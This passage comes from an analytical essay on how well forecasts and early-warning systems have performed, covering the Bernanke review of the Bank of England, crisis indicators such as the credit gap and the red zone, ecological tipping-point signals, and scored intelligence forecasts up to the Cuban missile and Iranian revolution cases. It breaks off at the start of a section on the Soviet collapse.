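Bernanke's 12 recommendations included modernizing the Bank's software, replacing or thoroughly revising COMPASS, and regularly tracing the causes of large errors. He also recommended putting less emphasis on the main forecast and using alternative scenarios more. The Fed's record suggests that scenarios without probabilities are hard to use as warnings, but Bernanke wanted them chiefly to compare interest-rate policies and show how much harm a risk would do.

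He also advised the Bank to stop publishing fan charts, which show a widening range of likely outcomes around a forecast. He thought they conveyed little useful information and that the committee adjusted them without much basis in data. The ECB, however, had started presenting its staff projections with fan charts in March 2023, partly to make uncertainty clearer after the same inflation shock. Neither bank tested whether fan charts help people to act on a forecast.

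The review was only partly independent, because the Bank commissioned it, the Bank's evaluation staff helped carry it out, and the reviewer had run another central bank. Outside economists were divided. Hendry and Muellbauer (2024) welcomed it in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting* and said that its diplomatic language exposed "deep-seated failings". In *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses edited by Aikman and Barwell (2024), Robert Wood of the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics called Bernanke's report "a huge missed opportunity". Aikman and Barwell (2026) report that critics also discussed questions Bernanke had left open, including whether the committee should publish its own expected path for interest rates and whether the forecast should belong to the staff.

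### What the Bank has changed

On the day of publication, the Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 recommendations. It had briefly followed similar advice from a 2012 review by David Stockton, the Fed's former research director. It published alternative scenarios in February and May 2015, but these then largely disappeared until late 2021.

The Bank of England's changes have gone further this time. Its main forecast used to represent the Monetary Policy Committee's best collective judgment, but it is now a projection that staff propose and a majority of the committee accepts as a reasonable baseline. In January 2026 the Bank published its first annual evaluation of forecast errors, along with the code behind the statistics. Staff have improved how COMPASS handles energy prices but have not replaced it as the central model.

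The evaluation found that the Bank's forecasts over the past decade had been at least as accurate as those of outside forecasters and several statistical models. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), a separate study, also found its inflation forecasts accurate relative to common benchmarks. These results support Bernanke's view that the Bank was no worse than others, but they are weaker evidence that it can give early warning, because the others also missed the inflation surge in 2021.

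The same evaluation also shows that the Bank had overestimated unemployment since 2015. Bernanke had written that long runs of errors in the same direction are a particularly strong sign that forecasters should rethink their model, and had suggested using persistent, uncorrected errors to test for groupthink. By that standard, a decade of unemployment forecasts that were too high deserves more attention than the inflation peak, which shocks can largely explain. These errors do not prove groupthink, since the Bank's own evaluators found and published them.

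The Bank of England has also changed its quarterly report. Its *Monetary Policy Report February 2026* (2026) discusses the lessons from the error evaluation and includes an annex of policy simulations. Its *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* (2026) gives scenarios alongside the main projection.

### Has the advice been tested?

Most of the recommendations have not yet been tested well enough to show whether they improved forecasts. The Bank's January 2026 evaluation mainly assesses forecasts made before its reforms. The IMF's method for finding advanced economies at risk identified the 2008 cases only when staff applied it after the crisis. The IMF's consultations with epidemiologists in March 2020 are more encouraging, because the 2011 evaluators had criticized it for ignoring outside experts. But one episode is not enough to show that its culture has changed.

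A real test began in 2026, when war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices again. In a report to Parliament, committee member Alan Taylor described a year of two halves. In the first, from September 2025 to February 2026, successive forecasts moved toward lower inflation and higher unemployment (Taylor (2026), in *Report to the Treasury Select Committee*). In July the Bank reported that energy prices were still volatile and higher than before the conflict, and three of the nine committee members voted to raise interest rates.

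The ECB still relies on futures prices. The baseline in its *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area* (2026), published in June, assumes that energy prices will fall fairly quickly over the next few quarters, as markets expected. Some of the risks staff had identified in March, including further rises in oil prices, had already started to materialize.

Using futures prices is defensible because forecasters have no proven way to beat the market consistently. But a central bank that uses them can repeat the 2021 error even with better models. A useful test would compare the scenarios published in 2026, including those that prove wrong, with inflation over the following year.

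## Tests of early-warning indicators

An early-warning system has a more modest aim than a growth forecast, which is to signal danger when its indicators cross set thresholds, usually without giving a date. Economists use the yield curve this way for US recessions. They have built similar systems for banking crises and for currency crises, in which investors abandon a country's money and its exchange rate collapses. Because these systems follow fixed rules, researchers can test them on crises their designers had not seen.

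### The signals method

Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) proposed the best-known early-warning method in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*. They monitored monthly indicators and treated an extreme reading as a signal that a currency crisis might come within 24 months. Berg and Pattillo (1999) rebuilt the system at the IMF in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*

1. Define a crisis. The method combines monthly falls in the exchange rate and in the central bank's foreign reserves into one index. A crisis occurs when the index is more than three standard deviations above its average.
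2. Choose an indicator and a threshold. The threshold is a percentile of each country's own history. If it is 80 for credit growth, any reading among the country's highest 20% is a signal.
3. Sort every month into one of four cells, depending on whether there was a signal and whether a crisis followed.
4. Pick the threshold with the lowest ratio of noise to signal.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
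|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] ÷ [A / (A + C)]

The noise-to-signal ratio is the false alarm rate divided by the hit rate, while Peirce's score is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. A threshold so strict that it gives a signal in 1% of pre-crisis months and never in quiet ones has a perfect noise-to-signal ratio of zero, although it misses 99% of pre-crisis months. Its Peirce score is only 0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

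Berg and Pattillo applied the method to 23 countries from 1970 to April 1995. Of the 15 original indicators, 8 had ratios below 1, so they carried some information. The best was the real exchange rate, which measures how expensive a country's goods are compared with foreign ones. Its ratio was 0.25, and a signal from it raised the chance of a crisis by 29 percentage points. Stock prices had a ratio of 1.59, so a crisis was less likely than usual after a signal from them.

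Kaminsky later combined the indicators into a single index, giving more weight to the less noisy ones, and estimated the probability of a crisis from how often crises had followed each level of the index.

### What a signal means when crises are rare

When crises are rare, even an indicator with a high hit rate can give mostly false alarms. Suppose a banking crisis starts in 4% of country-years, and an indicator has an 80% hit rate and a 20% false alarm rate. In 1,000 country-years there are 40 crises, and the indicator signals before 32 of them. It also signals in 192 of the 960 quiet years. Only 32 of the 224 signals, about 14%, are followed by a crisis.

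chance after a signal = b × h / [b × h + (1 − b) × f]

Here b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate. The signal is still informative, because the chance is only 1% when there is no signal. Even a perfect hit rate would raise the chance after a signal from 14% to only 17%, since most of the errors come from the many quiet years. For signals to be right half the time, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 3%.

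According to *Banking crises and recessions*, a Bank of England paper, up to 90% of the banking crises that its model predicted for 1981 to 2005 were false alarms, as were up to three-quarters of the recessions it predicted a year ahead. The model did much better after 2005, but crises were unusually common in those years.

The same indicator looks better with a longer window because more country-years count as coming before a crisis. About 12% of country-years come within three years before a crisis, and with that base rate, the chance of a crisis after a signal rises from 14% to 35% without any improvement in the indicator.

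### The Asian crisis of 1997

Berg and Pattillo tested how well the models available in late 1996 would have predicted the currency crises that began in Thailand in July 1997. They estimated each model using only data available by late 1996.

The signals model was slightly better than guessing. The test covered 460 country-months, of which 122 came within two years before a crisis. With an alarm whenever the estimated probability passed 50%, the model gave 6 alarms, 5 of them right, and missed 117 of the 122 months. With a cutoff of 25%, it gave 83 alarms, 31 of them right. A crisis followed within two years of 37% of these alarms and 24% of the months without one. At this cutoff, the Peirce score was 0.10, and the model was right in 69% of months, compared with 73% for a forecaster who never raised an alarm.

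The model also ranked 23 countries by risk, with the Philippines first, Brazil second and South Korea fourth. Thailand, which had the worst crisis, was 16th, and Indonesia was 18th. Brazil gave up its defense of the currency in January 1999, so that warning had some basis, but it came too early to count as a correct prediction.

Berg and Pattillo then added two variables, the current account balance (roughly, trade and income flows with other countries) and the level of bank money relative to reserves. Thailand rose to 7th, and the hit rate at the 25% cutoff rose from 25% to 32%. They made this change knowing how the crisis had turned out, so the improvement is weaker evidence of what an economist could have done in 1996.

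Two rival models failed when tested on the Asian crisis of 1997. Frankel and Rose estimated the probability of a currency crash from annual data on more than 100 developing countries. Their definition did not count any of the Asian devaluations as a crash in 1997 because they came late in the year. Sachs, Tornell and Velasco explained most of the differences in how severely countries were affected after Mexico's crisis of 1994–95, but the best version of their model explained only 5% of the differences in 1997.

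Tornell then published a slightly altered version of the second model that predicted 1997 well from the earlier data. Berg and Pattillo took this as a reason for caution, because if small changes turn failure into success, a researcher who has seen the outcome can usually find a version that works. Edison (2000), in the Federal Reserve paper *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, also found that a signals system anticipated some of the 1997–98 crises but had several weaknesses.

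### Two verdicts on 2008

Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, tried to explain why the crisis hit some countries harder than others. This should have been an easy task, because they already knew that a crisis had happened and when. They measured its severity in 107 countries by changes in output, share prices, credit ratings and exchange rates during 2008. They then tested more than 60 possible causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier, including bank regulation, credit growth, house prices and reserves.

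Rose and Spiegel found that only one possible cause of the 2008 crisis, the rise in share prices beforehand, held up reliably. They concluded that early-warning models, which must also predict timing, had poor prospects. *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* (2010) repeated the exercise with newer data and again found few reliable indicators.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, were more optimistic after testing the bank's existing indicators on the same crisis in *Assessing the risk of banking crises* (2009). Unusually strong growth in credit and asset prices had signalled trouble fairly well in several of the affected banking systems, including that of the United States.

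The BIS's main indicator is the credit gap, the ratio of private credit to GDP minus its slow-moving trend. The trend uses only past data, so officials can calculate the gap as events unfold. In *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann (2018) chose the thresholds with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio among those that caught at least two-thirds of crises. The two-thirds requirement rules out overly strict thresholds, which the ratio alone can favor.

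The best threshold for the credit gap was 9 percentage points. The gap exceeded it at some point in the three years before 24 of 30 crises, a hit rate of 80%. The noise-to-signal ratio implies a false alarm rate of about 21%. Both rates are almost the same as in the invented example above.

Aldasoro and colleagues warn readers not to confuse the share of crises preceded by a signal with the share of signals followed by a crisis. As a rule of thumb, they put the share of signals followed by a crisis at around 50%. With an 80% hit rate and a 21% false alarm rate, that would require about a fifth of the sample to fall within the three years before a crisis. Where crises are rarer, a smaller share of signals would be followed by one, even with the same hit and false alarm rates.

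The choice of threshold can also depend on very few events. In the United Kingdom, a threshold of 9 catches both crises in the data, in 1991 and 2007. A threshold above 11.5 misses the 2007 crisis, which cuts the hit rate from 100% to 50%. To compare indicators fairly, Aldasoro and colleagues had to use a sample of 19 crises, 12 of them from the global financial crisis.

Economists still disagree about how to measure the gap. According to *Measuring the Credit Gap*, the simple five-year growth rate of credit relative to GDP predicts crises more reliably than the BIS's trend method. Drehmann and Yetman (2021) compared several alternatives and found one that was marginally better than the BIS gap when all economies shared the same coefficients. The dispute matters in practice because international banking rules use the gap to guide how much extra capital banks should hold in a boom.

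Timing is the larger weakness. The San Francisco Fed's *Predicting Crises, Part I*, found that the US credit gap had been above 5% in every year since 2001. A bank that cut its lending at the first warning would have given up six years of profits. The gap often opens five to seven years before a crisis, and a test with a three-year horizon counts those early signals as false alarms.

The BIS also published current readings, which can be tested against events its economists could not have known about. In June 2017, the credit gap was 30.7 points in Hong Kong, 16.7 in China and 9.6 in Canada. A Bloomberg News headline, *Canada among nations most at risk of banking crisis, study says* (2018), was stronger than the economists' own wording, since they called the indicators only a first step in a broader analysis. None of these three economies had a systemic banking crisis in the next three years.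 The gap was also above its threshold in Switzerland. Under the BIS's own rule, all four signals were false alarms, although China's property developers ran into severe trouble from 2021 and the Swiss bank Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023.

### Credit and asset prices together

*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) has the strongest results. It challenges former US treasury secretary Timothy Geithner's view that "financial crises cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted." The data cover 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, with a crisis starting in 4% of country-years.

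Credit growth alone predicted little. A rise of one standard deviation in three-year credit growth raised the chance of a crisis within three years by about 5 percentage points. Greenwood and colleagues therefore looked for years in which credit and asset prices had both risen fast, which they called the red zone. A country is in the business red zone if its business credit growth over three years is in the top fifth of the sample and its stock market growth is in the top third. The household red zone uses household credit and house prices.

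In the business red zone, a crisis followed within one year 13% of the time and within three years 45% of the time, compared with about 7% within three years in normal times. The table shows how the results change with the definition of an alarm.

| Alarm | Country-years with an alarm | Followed by a crisis within three years | Crises that an alarm preceded | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
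| Business red zone | 75 | 45% | 20 of 50 | 11% |
| Household red zone | 114 | 37% | 21 of 44 | 16% |
| Either | 170 | 36% | 32 of 50 | 21% |
| Both at once | 19 | 79% | 7 of 44 | 3% |
| Either, with looser limits | 515 | 20% | 41 of 50 | 59% |

When an alarm requires both sectors to be in the red zone, about four out of five alarms are correct, but it misses 37 of 44 crises. The loosest alarm catches 41 of 50 crises, but 80% of its alarms are false. An alarm that requires either sector to be in the red zone has the highest Peirce score, 0.43.

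Greenwood and colleagues checked whether hindsight had produced the result. When they set the limits for each year using only earlier data, the business red zone raised the three-year chance of a crisis by 34 percentage points, compared with 38 in the main analysis. For households, the figure fell from 30 to 24. Ending the data in 2000 barely changed the business result and strengthened the household one. These checks are more demanding than most in the field, but the researchers still chose which variables to combine after the 2008 crisis. The 75 business alarms also represent fewer than 75 separate events, because a boom usually keeps a country in the red zone for several years in a row.

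Part of Greenwood and colleagues' analysis also helps explain why Rose and Spiegel found so little. In 2007 Germany was far from the red zone, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in it. When Greenwood and colleagues added that global share to their model, Germany's estimated chance of a crisis within three years was 37%, and its crisis came in 2008. Rose and Spiegel considered only national causes, so they could not detect risk that reached a country through its banks' foreign business. They also tried to explain the severity of a single worldwide episode, while Greenwood and colleagues predicted when crises start.

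The economy often looks healthy in the red zone. Output never fell by 2% or more in the first year after a business red-zone reading, but it fell that much within four years in 40% of cases. An official who recommended higher capital requirements in such a year would have had to make the case while growth figures were good.

Greenwood and colleagues calculate that governments should ignore early-warning signals only if acting on a false alarm does far more harm than missing a crisis. That conclusion also depends on whether the available measures can prevent a crisis or make it milder, which is harder to test than the signals' accuracy.

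### The bad tail of growth

Growth-at-risk is a way to measure the danger of a recession without setting an alarm threshold. Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019), in *Vulnerable Growth*, used quantile regression. An ordinary regression estimates average growth under given conditions. A quantile regression can instead estimate the growth rate that outcomes will fall below only 5% of the time:

5% growth-at-risk = a + b × financial conditions + c × current growth

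The Chicago Fed's index of financial conditions rises when borrowing becomes harder and markets more volatile. In US data starting in 1973, a deep recession became much more likely when financial conditions tightened, but easy conditions did little to raise the chance of a boom. The IMF has since used this method in its reports on financial stability.

Critics doubt that the growth-at-risk method gives much warning. Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020), in *When Is Growth at Risk?*, tested many financial and economic variables in 13 advanced economies and found that none gave robust and precise advance warning of the risk of very low growth. Financial variables also added little to the information in ordinary economic data. In *Backtesting Global Growth-at-Risk*, Brownlees and Souza (2021) found that a standard model using only the past volatility of growth was at least as accurate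 as growth-at-risk across 24 countries.

Market volatility and borrowing costs jump when a crisis begins, so the estimated lower tail of growth may worsen only after the trouble has started. Evidence for testing these estimates is also scarce. Even if a model were perfect, growth would be expected to fall below its predicted 5th percentile only about eight times in 40 years of quarterly data, and recessions make several of those quarters consecutive.

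The OECD has instead combined many weak models. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds to Assess Recession Risks in OECD Countries* (Chalaux, Turner and Cassimon, 2025) describes an algorithm named Doombot. For each of 20 countries, it tries many combinations of variables in probit models, the type Rudebusch and Williams used for the yield curve. It keeps the models that fit well and make economic sense, and averages their predictions.

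In tests on data the models had not used, the averaged probits beat a single probit at every horizon. They also matched random forests, which average many decision trees and which researchers at several institutions had considered superior. But every method was much better at predicting a recession in the next four quarters than in the four after that. Measures of current activity such as unemployment and industrial production mattered most for the next quarter or two, while credit and house prices mattered most further ahead.

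Random forests trained on all the countries together ranked risks well but rarely gave a probability above 50%, even when a recession was near. This flaw does not always show up in ordinary scores. The forests were among the best methods with an alarm threshold of 15% but the worst with a threshold of 50%.

Chalaux and colleagues also showed how much data revisions can improve a model's apparent accuracy. They reran the June 2008 forecasts with the latest GDP figures, which showed GDP falling in the first quarter of 2008 in seven more countries than the figures available at the time had. The revisions alone raised the estimated chance of a recession in those seven countries by 15 to 30 percentage points.

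### The Early Warning Exercise

In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, asked the IMF to work with the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, to provide early warning of economic and financial risks. The two bodies have since run a joint Early Warning Exercise twice a year, timed to the IMF's spring and autumn meetings. Staff combine statistical models with expert judgment to look for unlikely but plausible shocks and the weaknesses that would make them worse, but they do not try to predict when a crisis will come.

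The IMF and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) present the results of their Early Warning Exercise to finance ministers and central bank governors in private. The IMF described the methods in a 2010 publication, *The IMF-FSB Early Warning Exercise*, but it does not publish the warnings. There is a good reason for this secrecy, because an official list of fragile countries could start the run on a bank or a currency that it was meant to prevent. But without the list, outsiders cannot calculate a hit rate or a false alarm rate, even after more than 15 years of warnings.

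The IMF's published reports are a poor substitute for the confidential warnings that it and the Financial Stability Board give ministers. The reports did not anticipate the inflation of 2021, but ministers may have been warned of it privately. A single accurate warning, if made public, would not show that the early-warning exercise works, just as one accurate scenario does not show that the Federal Reserve staff's scenarios are reliable. The two institutions could release their warnings after about five years, as the Federal Reserve does with its staff forecasts, without endangering banks that were fragile when the warnings were given.

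### Generic signals of regime shifts

The indicators above are specific to finance. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for signals that might precede a regime shift in almost any system, even one that nobody fully understands. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) reviews the idea.

The main signal is critical slowing down. A stable lake recovers quickly after a storm stirs it up. As pollution brings the lake closer to a tipping point, it recovers more slowly, and each week's state looks more like the last. A simple model shows the effect:

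next deviation = ρ × current deviation + random shock

Here ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of a disturbance that remains after one period. The variance of the deviations is the variance of the shocks divided by (1 − ρ²). If ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, even though the shocks are no larger. Researchers therefore look for rising variance and rising correlation between successive readings.

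Dakos and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, found slowing down before all eight of the ancient abrupt climate shifts they examined. Carpenter and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, gradually added predatory fish to a lake until its food web changed, and compared it with an undisturbed lake nearby. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

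Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, objected to the use of historical cases like the eight climate shifts. Researchers pick these cases because a collapse occurred, but a chance run of bad shocks can also cause a collapse while the system's underlying stability stays the same. During such a run the readings drift in one direction, which looks like slowing down. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems whose stability never changed and selected the ones that collapsed. In these, the usual statistics falsely signaled approaching instability far more often than they should have.

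Even if a signal appeared before every past collapse studied, that tells us little about how often the same signal appears without any loss of stability. Some collapses may also give no signal at all. Ditlevsen and Johnsen's *Tipping points* (2010) found no slowing of recovery from small disturbances before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age recorded in Greenland ice, and concluded that chance fluctuations had probably caused them.

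This objection applies less to studies of financial crises that also include quiet years, as the study by Greenwood and colleagues does. Ecologists can avoid it by repeating experiments on similar systems, pushing some toward a tipping point and leaving others alone, but nobody can do this with a whole climate or a national economy.

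## Intelligence forecasts and strategic surprise

Governments ask intelligence agencies to warn of wars, coups and revolutions. The agencies usually state likelihoods in words, so a minister who reads that a coup is "unlikely" has no number to check later. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) found that US intelligence agencies had never systematically measured how accurate their estimates were.

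The evidence is incomplete. Researchers have scored a few archives of everyday forecasts, and historians and official reviewers have reconstructed famous surprises. Analysts did very well in the best of the archives, but they missed the key event in most of the case histories.

### A Canadian archive

The largest public test of intelligence forecasts comes from the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat in Ottawa, which writes strategic assessments for the Canadian government. Alan Barnes, who ran the division, gave his analysts a fixed list of verbal terms and tied each one to a number, such as 10% for "very unlikely" and 90% for "almost certain." The analysts recorded the numbers in internal copies of their reports, while officials elsewhere saw only the words. Barnes's co-author David Mandel, a behavioral scientist, explained the system in the magazine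 Policy Options.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts that 15 analysts wrote from March 2005 to December 2011. One forecast, edited for secrecy, was that neither of two countries was at all likely to launch an offensive war within six months. Another was that distrust would almost certainly stop a country and a group from turning a relationship of convenience into a stronger alliance. Many of the analysts' judgments were left out of the scoring.

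| Stage | Judgments left |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Forecasts without an "if" attached | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numeric probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Final set, without team forecasts and incomplete records | 1,514 |

Two experts from outside the division judged the outcomes of the forecasts. As a check, both judged the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90% of them.

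The analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases, and the area under the ROC curve was 0.94. Their Brier score was 0.074, against 0.240 for always forecasting the base rate, which gives a skill score of about 69%. The professional economists in the Philadelphia Fed's panel had a skill score of about 55% when they judged whether the US was already in recession.

Calibration was also good, with a typical gap of 12.7 percentage points between the stated probability and how often the events happened. Most of the gap came from underconfidence. Events that analysts thought likely happened even more often than they had stated, and events they thought unlikely happened even less often. Mandel and Barnes showed that a simple formula could correct much of this after the fact:

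corrected probability = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

Here p is the analyst's probability, and setting a above 1 pushes it toward 0 or 1. The best value of a was 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92%. The correction reduced the typical gap to 4.2 points, but this was measured on the same forecasts used to choose a.

Mandel and Barnes also produced a practical version of the adjustment that used only the numbers on the analysts' own scale, changing 10% to zero and 90% to certainty. This would improve the average score, but the rule is dangerous for anyone worried about surprise, because the minister would be told that analysts had ruled out a war they had only called very unlikely. They advised other agencies not to make their forecasts more extreme without first studying their own records.

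Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that occurred from those that did not, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.951 and 0.909, respectively. The area was 0.966 for easier forecasts and 0.913 for harder ones. Discrimination was about the same for important and less important subjects, and for horizons shorter and longer than six months.

In most experiments people are overconfident about hard questions, but these analysts were underconfident, especially about hard questions and those that mattered most to policy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are careful because they must defend their judgments to managers and skeptical readers. In earlier research by the political scientist Philip Tetlock, forecasts by the best of the academics and other political experts he scored explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadian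 analysts' forecasts. Accountability may explain some of the difference, but so may the choice of questions, since Tetlock set the questions for his experts and the analysts mostly decided for themselves which forecasts to put in a report.

The study was not fully independent, because Barnes had directed the analysts and helped classify the forecasts by seniority and difficulty. The exclusions are a smaller worry, because the Brier score rose only to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes gave partial scores to forecasts with ambiguous outcomes, and to 0.097 when they treated the forecasts without numbers as 50% guesses. *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel, Barnes and Richards, 2014) had found the same combination of accuracy and underconfidence in 1,422 forecasts that included reports by interdepartmental committees.

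Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tested whether the good scores came from easy questions. They used a larger set of 3,622 forecasts, of which they could turn 2,013 into probabilities. The headline judgments at the front of reports were as accurate as the rest. Near-certain forecasts, presumably the easiest, were worse than less certain ones at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't. These results make it unlikely that easy questions explain the scores. They don't show how well analysts forecast change, since a headline judgment can be that a government will survive.

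The remaining 1,609 forecasts, or 44%, were worded too imprecisely to score. Even when Mandel and Barnes assigned each of these a probability of 50%, the forecasts as a whole did much better than several guessing strategies.

### What readers take the words to mean

The Canadian scores measure the accuracy of what analysts meant, which officials who read only the words may interpret differently. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of the Canadian work and found that accuracy fell substantially when readers relied on their own interpretation of the verbal terms.

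Before the failed US-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, put the chance of success at about 30%. *Value of Precision* (2017) recounts that in their report to President Kennedy, they wrote only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he misread as favorable. The general who wrote the report said he had expected people to understand the phrase as "not too good".

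*Value of precision* analyzes 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and finds that they consistently became less accurate when rounded into the broad categories that US analysts use. The loss did not depend on extreme probabilities or short horizons. These results weaken an argument analysts sometimes make for vague language, that precise numbers would be false precision.

### American reports and a prediction market

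Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, found a way to score reports that give no numerical probabilities. They applied it to the declassified key judgments of two National Intelligence Estimates and eight reports by the commercial firms Stratfor and Jane's. Reviewers read each document and stated the probability that its language implied, and subject experts who had not seen the forecasts judged what had happened.

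It can be hard to tell whether an intelligence forecast was right. The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq stated that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence". Five reviewers read that as a 70% to 85% probability that outsiders would not be a major driver. One expert later judged the forecast wrong, and another couldn't judge it because "major driver" was too vague.

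Experts could judge the outcome of 144 forecasts. Where the language implied 80%, 28 of 34 events happened, or 82%. Where it implied 60%, 7 of 15 did. The forecasts were slightly overconfident, unlike the Canadian ones, but the strength of the wording was a useful guide to what would happen. Lehner and colleagues had expected analysts to greatly overrate their own accuracy, and reported that the results contradicted this expectation. The sample of ten documents, only two of them from US agencies, is too small to say much about those agencies. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues later published the method in a journal article, *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012).

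The US agencies also ran a classified prediction market, where analysts bet points on future events and the price served as the group's forecast. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, posted 99 questions drawn from 41 respected agency reports on this market. For each question, one to four experienced analysts read the report and stated the probability it implied. The market was more accurate, with an average error of 0.302 against 0.416 for the reports as these analysts understood them.

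The market had newer information because its questions went up 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. However, Stastny and Lehner found that the market's lead was smallest after the longest delays. Readers who also took later events into account reduced the reports' error only to 0.394.

Mandel's (2019) commentary, *Too soon to tell*, argued that the comparison had mostly measured the people reading the reports rather than the reports themselves. Readers had to give their own forecasts before saying what a report implied, and the two sets of numbers correlated at 0.52. The table gives Mandel's Brier scores.

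| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Readers' own forecast, after the report | 0.150 |
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecast, before the report | 0.194 |
| Report with later events, as readers interpreted it | 0.238 |
| Report, as readers interpreted it | 0.252 |

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The readers' own guesses and the numbers they took from the reports were forecasts of the same events, so the two would be correlated even if the readers had copied every report perfectly. But the readers' unaided guesses were about as accurate as the market, which weakens the case that pooling many people's opinions explains the result. Market participants could also choose which questions to bet on.

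Both sides' figures suggest that the reports were hard to interpret. For 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader, two readers inferred probabilities from the same report that differed by at least 50 percentage points. But the reports did contain useful analysis. In 32 of the 37 cases where readers moved their own forecast away from the report's, the new forecast was more accurate.

Judging by Stastny and Lehner's calibration figures, only about 18 of the 99 events happened. A forecaster who always said "no" would therefore have had a Brier score of about 0.18, slightly better than the market and much better than the reports. The comparison is rough because Mandel's scores count each question once per reader.

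A forecaster who always says "no" never gives a warning. If an implied probability above 60% counts as a warning, the reports caught 11 of the 18 events that happened, with 18 false alarms, and the market caught 10, with 11 false alarms. Their Peirce scores were about 0.39 and 0.42, so the market was only slightly better at separating the events that happened from those that didn't.

Stastny and Lehner compared calibration across studies using the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Lower is better.

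| Forecasts | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Canadian analysts (Mandel and Barnes) | 0.016 |
| Mostly commercial reports (Lehner and colleagues) | 0.018 |
| Tetlock's political experts | 0.025 |
| US prediction market (Stastny and Lehner) | 0.047 |
| US written reports (Stastny and Lehner) | 0.097 |

They had no firm explanation for the poor US figures but thought their questions were unusually hard. The type of question probably mattered too. One example, which they invented to resemble the real questions, is whether two armed groups will clash, with at least 100 deaths in a week, before a given date. Such questions are about new events. Most such events don't happen, and both the reports and the market overestimated how often they would.

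### Missiles in Cuba, 1962

Governments later declassified documents on the best-known strategic surprises. On September 19, 1962, US intelligence agencies issued Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62 on the Soviet military build-up in Cuba. They recognized that the Soviet Union could gain a considerable military advantage by placing medium-range nuclear missiles there, but thought a submarine base was more likely. They judged that either step would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and gave no numerical probabilities.

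The first Soviet missiles had reached Cuba by ship about ten days before the U.S. intelligence estimate of September 19, 1962. A U-2 spy plane photographed them on October 14, 25 days after the estimate.

The evidence available in September was poor. Cuban refugees had reported missiles long before there were any, so analysts had learned to discount such reports. Officials had kept U-2 flights away from western Cuba for more than a month because they feared losing a plane to the island's new air-defense missiles. The CIA's director, John McCone, thought the Soviets must have installed those defenses to protect something more valuable. He was right, but he was inferring a motive, and Moscow had given other countries the same defenses without sending nuclear missiles.

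Sherman Kent chaired the board that wrote the September 1962 US intelligence estimate, which judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to place nuclear missiles in Cuba. He later defended the estimate, arguing that the analysts had correctly understood Soviet interests and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had made a mistake. The Soviet Union did have to withdraw the missiles. But an agency that assumes its opponent will avoid serious mistakes will fail to anticipate many of its most important moves.

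### Iran, 1978

In August 1978 the CIA reported that Iran was "not in a revolutionary or even a 'prerevolutionary' situation". A month later the Defense Intelligence Agency expected the Shah, Iran's ruler, to stay in power for the next ten years. He left the country on January 16, 1979, and the revolutionaries took power in February.

The 1978 forecasts on Iran gave no probabilities, and their wording left little room for doubt. Analysts knew about the protests, which had recurred since January. They knew much less about the opposition, because US officials had little contact with it, and they didn't know that the Shah had cancer. The CIA had few Iran specialists. US intelligence agencies began a National Intelligence Estimate on Iran that year but never finished it.

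The political scientist Robert Jervis, who reviewed for the CIA the failure to anticipate the Iranian revolution, found that analysts believed the Shah would use his army if the protests became a real threat. As long as he held back, they concluded that the threat was not serious. Only events that came too late to serve as a warning could disprove their belief.

Policymakers also misjudged the situation. On November 9, 1978, the US ambassador, William Sullivan, sent Washington a cable titled "Thinking the Unthinkable", which raised the possibility that the Shah would fall. The White House continued to support the Shah, who left ten weeks later. The warning may have come too late to change much, but it left officials time to prepare for a new government.

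### The Soviet collapse, 1989–91

The Soviet case is often described as a complete failure. The declassified estimates give a more mixed picture.

| Date | Main judgment | Time before the Soviet Union dissolved |
|---|---|---|
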